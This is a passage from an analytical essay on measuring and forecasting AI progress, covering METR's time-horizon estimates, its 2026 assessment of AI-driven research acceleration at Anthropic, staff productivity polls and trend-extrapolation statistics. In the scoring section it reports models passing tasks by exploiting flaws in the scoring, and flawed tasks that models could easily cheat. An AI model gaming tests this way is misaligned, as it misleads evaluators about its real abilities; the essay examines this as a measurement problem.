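In its March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, METR explains that the statistical mistake it had corrected came from a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every fitted curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. The mistake therefore slightly exaggerated growth. Cutting a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about eight times in two years, so cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling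 time by roughly 4%.

Errors in estimated task lengths could matter more. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' guesses at a task's length fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because these guesses are so noisy, the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

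A slightly more reliable model can also get a shorter estimated horizon. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12.

These problems may exaggerate recent growth, but they probably don't account for all of the acceleration. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the published horizons doubled about every 138 days. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is much lower, at 5 hours and 20 minutes, when it uses only private tasks and adjusts for noise in their lengths. With that estimate, the doubling time is about 163 days. This is still shorter than the 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but the apparent speed-up is only about half as large.

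An independent reanalysis gives more reason to trust the trend than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the hard tasks would take an average professional longer than METR's times indicate, and the true horizon has grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

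Evaluators must also choose how to score runs in which the model cheated, and METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on that choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completes 40 honestly and passes another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate is 60% if those 20 count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if the evaluators leave them out. Its 50% horizon would then be longer than these tasks, shorter than them or the same length, respectively. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheats as successes exaggerates progress. Counting them all as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

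By February 2026, METR (2026) already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In a further METR update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Exponential growth counts as a constant rate here, so by itself it isn't evidence of further acceleration.

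### Work that a computer can't score

The November update also tested judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither the ECI nor the older time horizons measure such abilities well.

This omission certainly inflates the measured level of ability if people read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of ordinary work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. The omission probably also inflates the measured acceleration, because reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer.

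Some evidence points the other way. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends beyond software and research, including in self-driving and computer use, although levels of ability differed widely. AI can therefore be less capable in one domain than in another and still improve as fast. But METR considers much of that data less robust than its own, and most of the models in use today came later.

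Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks, so their results overstate what AI can do in an actual laboratory, and by a growing margin. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate, but they are evidence against assuming that real research tasks follow METR's doubling time.

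### Reliability and cost

A model that fails half the time is useful only when someone can cheaply check its work and try again. The 50% horizon therefore says little about jobs in which failure is expensive. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same fitted curve:

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. For Opus 4.6 it comes to about 1 hour and 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability would give about 20 seconds. Nobody should take that number literally, since it depends almost entirely on how the curve treats a few failures on very short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

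To judge the pace of progress, it matters whether the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. METR describes the two trends as very similar, but some readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to return to a slower path after OpenAI's o3, while the 50% horizon kept climbing steeply. METR's March analysis suggests that part of this gap comes from the method. Noise in the task lengths and occasional failures on easy tasks raise the strongest models' 50% horizons and lower their 80% horizons. If Opus 4.6 had passed all the tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would nearly double to over 2 hours, and the gap between its two horizons would shrink from tenfold to less than fivefold. The 50% series therefore probably overstates recent growth in what models can do reliably, but by less than a simple comparison of the two charts suggests.

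Trends in top scores can overstate or understate progress because they leave out changes in cost. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its intelligence index on 1 September, compared with 62 for Claude Fable 5. The newer model also cost 20% more per task, so part of the gain may have come from spending more. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost. The previous best score was 63, from Claude Opus 5, so a chart of top scores would show a three-point gain from Fable 5.1 and none from Astra, even though Astra could run about two and a half times as many tasks on the same budget.

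### Full marks, faulty questions and leaks

Saturation, when models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, usually makes progress look slower than it is, and it affects the newest models most. The ECI reduces the problem by adding harder benchmarks. In METR's estimates, a shortage of hard tasks can have the opposite effect, because with few long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve, failures on easy tasks can raise the estimated horizon.

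Faulty questions can also hide or exaggerate progress. METR's January revision removed 15 tasks and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat. If a test marks correct answers as wrong, no model can reach full marks, and the strongest models lose the most, which hides progress among them. A task with a loophole exaggerates progress if newer models are better at finding it.

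Leaked questions can exaggerate progress too, because newer models have had more chances to see them in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cuts the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones behind the difference. METR suspects the difference arises because those tasks involve making code or training methods work better, which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at.

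## Evidence from inside a laboratory: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Public scores come mostly from released models, and they can't show why those models improved. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal records of how it develops its models, which gave METR better evidence on both points. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

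### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of the data it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and past efficiency gains, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

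Three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR could therefore follow progress almost up to the day it stopped work. But it neither requested nor received access to these models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it had to rely on the scores in Anthropic's records.

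Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against letting a second group of evaluators read the full report in confidence,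 since competitors would not see it.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published evidence. But METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together. There is therefore little reason to assume that the redacted evidence would settle the question.

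METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens for its data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

Future assessments may be easier to check. In October, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The arrangement allows METR to publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

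### How much faster

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. METR's other estimates differ considerably:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 |
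| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Range that would not surprise METR, all evidence considered | 1.3–3 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, and that the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. According to METR, most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

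To see why this assumption matters, suppose a model improves from 50% to 60% on a test in one year, and a few years later a stronger model improves from 90% to 95%, also in one year. With the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, the later gain in capability is 1.84 times the earlier one. If the difficulty of the tasks follows a normal distribution instead, the same scores give a ratio of only 1.43. The choice of curve has the greatest effect near full marks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

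METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up comes from a low starting point. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress, and the higher figure could still be right.

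Anthropic's real progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the public ECI, Anthropic had the best released model at the end of June 2024 and at the end of June 2026, but OpenAI led at the end of each half-year in between. When a company falls behind and then catches up, its own scores accelerate even if the best models in the field improve at a steady rate.

However, catching up can't explain progress after Anthropic regained the lead, and it was the newest models that raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump.

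Unreleased models have no release date, so METR placed them on the timeline by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. A fair comparison needs the same kind of date for every model. If employees always get a model two months before the public, for example, dating the older models by public release and the newest by internal access would make twelve months of progress appear to take ten, overstating the recent rate by 20%.

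The index could also exaggerate progress if Anthropic trains its models with its internal tests in mind, a possibility raised in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. This would create a false acceleration only if Anthropic had begun to tune its models to the tests more heavily, because adding the same number of points to every model's score would not change the rate.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR says it could therefore be overestimating the acceleration in wider ability. It also says it could be underestimating it, because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. The models' poor judgement in METR's later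 tests strengthens the concern about overestimation, although those tests measured the level of ability and not how fast it was rising.

Before seeing the internal evidence, METR thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence on larger training runs. Afterwards, most of the team came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, though some still disagreed. This change of mind is more persuasive than agreement from people who already expected acceleration.

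### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Doubling the rate of progress that way would have required compute to grow much faster than before. Suppose a company's index rises by 12 points a year, and half of that comes from training compute that triples every year. If the other half stays the same, reaching 24 points a year would require 18 points from compute, so compute would have to grow 27-fold a year. METR had Anthropic's records of training compute, where a change that large would have been hard to miss.

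This weakens one of the main alternative explanations for Anthropic's recent results. Forecasting AI Futures had suggested that Claude Mythos Preview improved so much because it belonged to a new class of larger models, and that progress might slow once compute returned to its usual path. But METR's conclusion covers only training compute, so more compute for experiments could still have contributed.

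Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR reached this figure by judgement, after ruling out one large cause and finding the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

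If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Hiring could plausibly account for the rest of the increase, or for much more of it. At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the number of researchers would by itself raise the pace by 52%, as long as ideas had not become harder to find. METR saw how Anthropic's staff had grown, but the public can't use those numbers to check METR's guess.

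METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the faster pace of late 2025. A survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May fits this view. The workers thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. A gradual increase like this doesn't easily explain a sudden doubling of the pace in October 2025, although fitting two straight lines can make a gradual change look sudden.

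Under this explanation, other causes first doubled the pace, and AI later accounted for most of the doubling. For that to be true, either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the pace kept rising during the year. Public data can't test whether either happened. METR does cite signs that some growth rates have recently risen further as one reason its estimate may be too low.

### Why the staff polls count for little

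In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They answered by clicking on emoji. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's speed at work is not the same as the whole company's.

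Even if the answers were accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. A team that does 55% of its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed becomes only about twice as fast overall. An employee who thinks only of the faster work when answering will report a speed-up of 12 times. People also struggle to distinguish working faster from achieving more. The workers in METR's May survey reported a median speed-up of 3 times, well above the gain they reported in the value of their work.

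Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to interpret such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued having AI as much as having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. By the same standard, the twelvefold figure would require a company to value its AI tools as much as having its technical staff do everything twelve times as fast.

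The change in the poll results may be more informative than the results themselves. A few months earlier, when employees were using Claude Mythos 5, they reported a gain about half as large. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, the real gain also roughly doubled. Nobody knows whether they did, and different people may have answered the two polls.

Counts of code don't depend on self-reports, but they are an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times its earlier level, and cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that in each of several standard economic models, an eightfold increase implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. His calculation assumes that the new code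 is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling research output would speed up progress by only about half, which is within the range METR considers plausible. A true twelvefold increase in research input would make progress about 4.4 times as fast, well above that range. The polls therefore either overstate AI's effect or leave out much of what limits Anthropic's research.

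### Bottlenecks

METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It is not confident in this result, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed these details, so outsiders can't tell what changed METR's mind.

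Progress won't necessarily speed up just because no bottleneck would stop it. A laboratory short of chips for experiments could keep improving its models but gain little from more automated researchers. METR is aware of the difference. It infers a significant risk of faster acceleration, partly because it saw no strongly diminishing returns, but acknowledges that it may have missed important bottlenecks.

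So far, the speed-up has come mostly from AI helping people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might do so soon. The assessment therefore provides evidence about the first stage of the feedback loop, in which people still do the steps that AI can't, but not about how the loop would behave once AI did all the research.

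### Anthropic's own estimates

In its August report on the risks of its models, Anthropic had already estimated how much AI sped up its research. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's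 central estimate, but readers could not have told from it how close that estimate was to 2.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

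Part of the difference between "less than two" and "about two" may come from different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's headline figure is the present pace relative to the past pace. METR's central guesses imply that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as calculated above, if AI contributed nothing during the earlier period. If AI was already making research 1.2 times as fast then, the present figure rises to about 1.9. Whether AI has doubled the pace therefore depends partly on how much it was helping in 2024 and 2025, which is very hard to establish now.

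METR had already objected to Anthropic's evidence when it reviewed the February risk report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended better surveys and additional measures that would reveal acceleration earlier.

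Anthropic's automation index, a newer measure, tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. In September, Anthropic estimated that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the curve used. If the February share was 1%, a straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an exponential curve reaches it before the end of 2026. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes when Claude leads it.

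When METR's assessment appeared, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make it want to report fast progress, but crossing a threshold in its safety policy would give it a reason to report slower progress.

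### Evidence from one company

Anthropic may be an unusual case. It has some of the strongest AI tools, its staff know them well, and much of its research involves writing code. The OpenAI figures that Naam cites suggest smaller gains, but they can't show that OpenAI's progress has been slower because they measure different things from the AECI.

The causes of Anthropic's speed-up determine how far the result applies to other laboratories. If it comes mainly from coding tools, and other laboratories have equally good ones, their models should show a similar acceleration once evaluators include unreleased models. If it comes from research methods that Anthropic keeps secret, other laboratories may not benefit for some time. A comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help distinguish these cases, especially if METR could date and score unreleased models the same way at each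 company.

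## How far a fitted trend can be extended

A forecaster who extends the recent pace of AI progress assumes that the pace has lasting causes, but luck alone can produce a fairly convincing speed-up.

### Clusters that arise by chance

Suppose AI breakthroughs arrive at random, two a year on average, and none makes another more likely. The number in any one year then follows the Poisson distribution:

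$$\Pr(k \text{ breakthroughs}) = \frac{2^k e^{-2}}{k!}.$$

If breakthroughs occur independently at a constant average rate of two a year, about one year in seven (14%) will have four or more, and about as many will have none. Over five years, the chance of at least one year with four or more is 54%. Someone who lived through such a year could easily conclude that progress had doubled, although the underlying rate had not changed.

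Longer runs are much better evidence, since the probability of two such years in a row is only 2%. The ECI has kept up its faster rate since 2024, which is hard to attribute to chance alone. But real breakthroughs make others more likely, as when one laboratory shows that a method works and its rivals adopt it. They therefore cluster more than the formula predicts, and a single remarkable year is even weaker evidence about the next one.

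### Where the line begins

People often start a trend line at a famous breakthrough, which can make the line too steep. Suppose breakthroughs occur at random, twice a year on average, and each adds 5 points to an index, so the long-run rate is 10 points a year. A one-year window that opens just before a breakthrough contains that one and, on average, two more, for a rise of 15 points. If the window also ends just after a breakthrough, because that is when people ask for forecasts, it contains four on average. The index then appears to rise by 20 points a year, twice the true rate. A five-year window that starts and ends at breakthroughs in the same way gives an average of 12 points a year, an error of 20% instead of 100%.

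The trend in the real ECI is also sensitive to the starting date. The top score rose by 16.3 points a year from June 2024 to June 2026, but by 13.2 points a year from December 2024 to June 2026. Only the earlier start includes the jump to o1. Extended three years ahead, the two trends differ by about 9 points, which corresponded to nearly two doublings of the time horizon when the index launched. Either starting date is defensible, depending on whether one expects jumps like o1 to recur as a normal part of progress.

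### How forecast errors grow

The best-tested account of how quickly such forecasts go wrong comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who studied the falling costs of many technologies. Their simplest model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. With an ordinary trend line, costs are expected to return to the line after a good year, whereas in the random walk a good year permanently changes the starting point for later years. The random walk seems closer to how research works, because laboratories don't forget a useful method.

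The forecaster doesn't know $\mu$ and estimates it as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. All the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the last value minus the first, divided by $m$. The first year therefore matters as much as the last, which is why an unusual starting point does so much damage. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the typical error is

$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

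The $\tau$ under the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from the error in the estimated slope. In multiples of $K$, the formula gives:

| Years of data | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.46 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 2.19 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.73 | 3.2 |

These are errors in a logarithm, so they translate into multiples. If $K$ is 0.3, a three-year forecast typically misses by a factor of 2.8 with one year of data and 1.7 with twenty. (The one-year figure assumes that the forecaster already knows $K$, since the size of the noise can't be estimated from a single yearly change.) More history improves the estimate of the slope but doesn't make future shocks predictable, so a considerable error remains even with unlimited data.

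Error in the slope becomes the larger source of forecast error once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. METR's series covers about seven years, but the faster growth began only in 2024. A forecaster who uses only the data from this recent period can forecast about two years ahead before error in the slope dominates. Using the whole series gives a steadier estimate of the growth rate, but that rate may no longer apply.

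### What happened to 53 other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data. At each of many past dates, they fitted the trend to the five preceding yearly changes in cost, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to beer.

The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but were typically about 1.4 times as large. Farmer and Lafond could match the results by assuming that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Using more history reduced the errors, at least up to 16 years. The longest forecasts were slightly too optimistic, though the bias was statistically clear only for forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Some trends broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless.

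This supports extrapolation, but it doesn't justify a precise forecast. Solar panel prices had fallen about 10% a year over 33 years of data. Farmer and Lafond's method, applied in 2013, when panels cost 82 cents per watt, gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18, and there is a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

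The test also makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to drop, and today's forecasters likewise cannot yet check whether AI will keep improving.

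AI also improves faster than any technology in the sample, and the faster technologies were noisier. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 57% a year and whose noise, $K$, was 0.83. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relation between speed and noise would give a $K$ of about 0.92 for a quantity that doubles every seven months. With seven years of data, a three-year forecast would then typically miss by a factor of nearly seven. This calculation extends the relation beyond the range of its data, so it is more a warning about fast trends than an estimate for AI.

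### Four months or seven

With exponential growth, a modest disagreement about the doubling time leads to a large disagreement about future capability. Serious estimates of the time horizon's doubling time include 4 months, based on recent growth, and 7 months, based on growth since 2019. Over two years, the first gives 64-fold growth and the second about 11-fold. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. By February 2028, the faster trend would take the horizon to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, and the slower one to about 129 hours, or about three working weeks.

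Dates are less sensitive to the choice of trend. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. The fast trend reaches it in about 15 months, in May 2027, and the slow one in about 27 months, in spring 2028. Two forecasters can therefore disagree sixfold about AI's horizon on a given day but by only a year about when it will reach a particular milestone. The gap in dates widens for more distant milestones.

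The starting level is uncertain too. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on its original tasks at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limits, METR adds that errors had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. A twofold error in the starting level shifts every forecast date by one doubling time, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows as the trend is extended. Using a doubling time of 4 months instead of 7 changes the forecast horizon by a factor of two after about nine months, and from then on the choice of doubling time matters more than a twofold error in the starting level.

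### Curves that fit and curves that continue

A curve can fit a long record well and still have the wrong shape. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population in 1960. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which no population can do.

The current dispute about AI is whether growth will instead level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a ceiling, to the time horizons of 15 leading models. METR had placed the curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, before their paper was published in February 2026.

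Much of the difference comes from how the two groups measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same at 2 minutes as at 2 hours. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, where predicting 2 hours instead of 4 counts 3,600 times as much as predicting 2 minutes instead of 4. The few most recent models therefore largely determine their curve. Their sigmoid had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR did not try to minimise that error.

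The plain sigmoid's ceiling already looks too low. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one places in June 2025. Leading models released that year, before and after June, had time horizons between about one hour and three and a half hours, so the ceiling can't be much above seven hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, is well above that on METR's standard estimate, though not on its lower, adjusted one.

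Ge and colleagues' second model treats an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the ability to reason in writing, each following its own sigmoid. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined forecast is almost the same as METR's until July 2026 and then flattens. In METR's November update, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a general plateau, but the update covers only the first few months in which the two forecasts differ.

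The plateau in this model depends on treating reasoning as a single breakthrough with no successor. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of many evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing roughly exponentially, though more slowly over time, and levels off only after the last one. The fitted curve can't be used to predict how many more breakthroughs there will be, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts. If breakthroughs as large as reasoning came at random every three years on average, the chance of none in the next three years would be 37%, so a plateau would be quite possible but not the most likely outcome.

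Ge and colleagues state most of these limits themselves. They had too few models to test the curves on data held back from the fit, their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, and nobody has verified that the two technologies multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

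*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in a list of premature predictions that a trend would flatten. The list also includes official forecasts for solar power. Year after year, forecasters expected growth to level off, but it continued at the same rate. These cases show that a forecaster can know that a trend must end without knowing when. But the list includes only failed predictions, so it can't show how often predictions of a plateau are right.

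### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially double every year. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 1,000 and one has a ceiling of 100:

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

After three years, the values are within 7% of each other, although one ceiling is ten times as high as another. The reason is visible in the formula. Far below its ceiling $L$, a sigmoid with growth rate $k$ and inflection at time $t_0$ is approximately

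$$L\,e^{-k t_0}\,e^{k t}.$$

Early data determine the growth rate $k$ and the product $L\,e^{-kt_0}$, but not the ceiling $L$ and the inflection time $t_0$ separately, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection can produce nearly the same early curve.

At its inflection point, a sigmoid is at half the value predicted by the exponential that matches its early growth. METR's usual error for a single model is also about a factor of two, so one measurement can't reliably reveal a ceiling until progress is halfway to it. Measurements of several models could reveal it sooner if their errors were independent, but the models are tested on the same tasks, so they share many of the errors.

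Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not be equally difficult to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This analysis also predicted held-back results better than the version that assumes a constant increase in difficulty.

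Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the horizons. But GPT-4 started near the bottom of the flat region and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had left it, so some of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 took relatively little underlying progress. The growth continued afterwards, which suggests that the underlying progress was faster later on. Forecasting month-long horizons requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising with task length in the same way beyond the longest tasks in the data, where there could be another flat stretch or a steep one.

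### When acceleration becomes visible

Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies AI capability by the same factor. Their average rate of arrival stays constant under steady growth. Under acceleration, each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, following the growth law from the theory of the feedback loop, until capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which Li and colleagues call an explosion.

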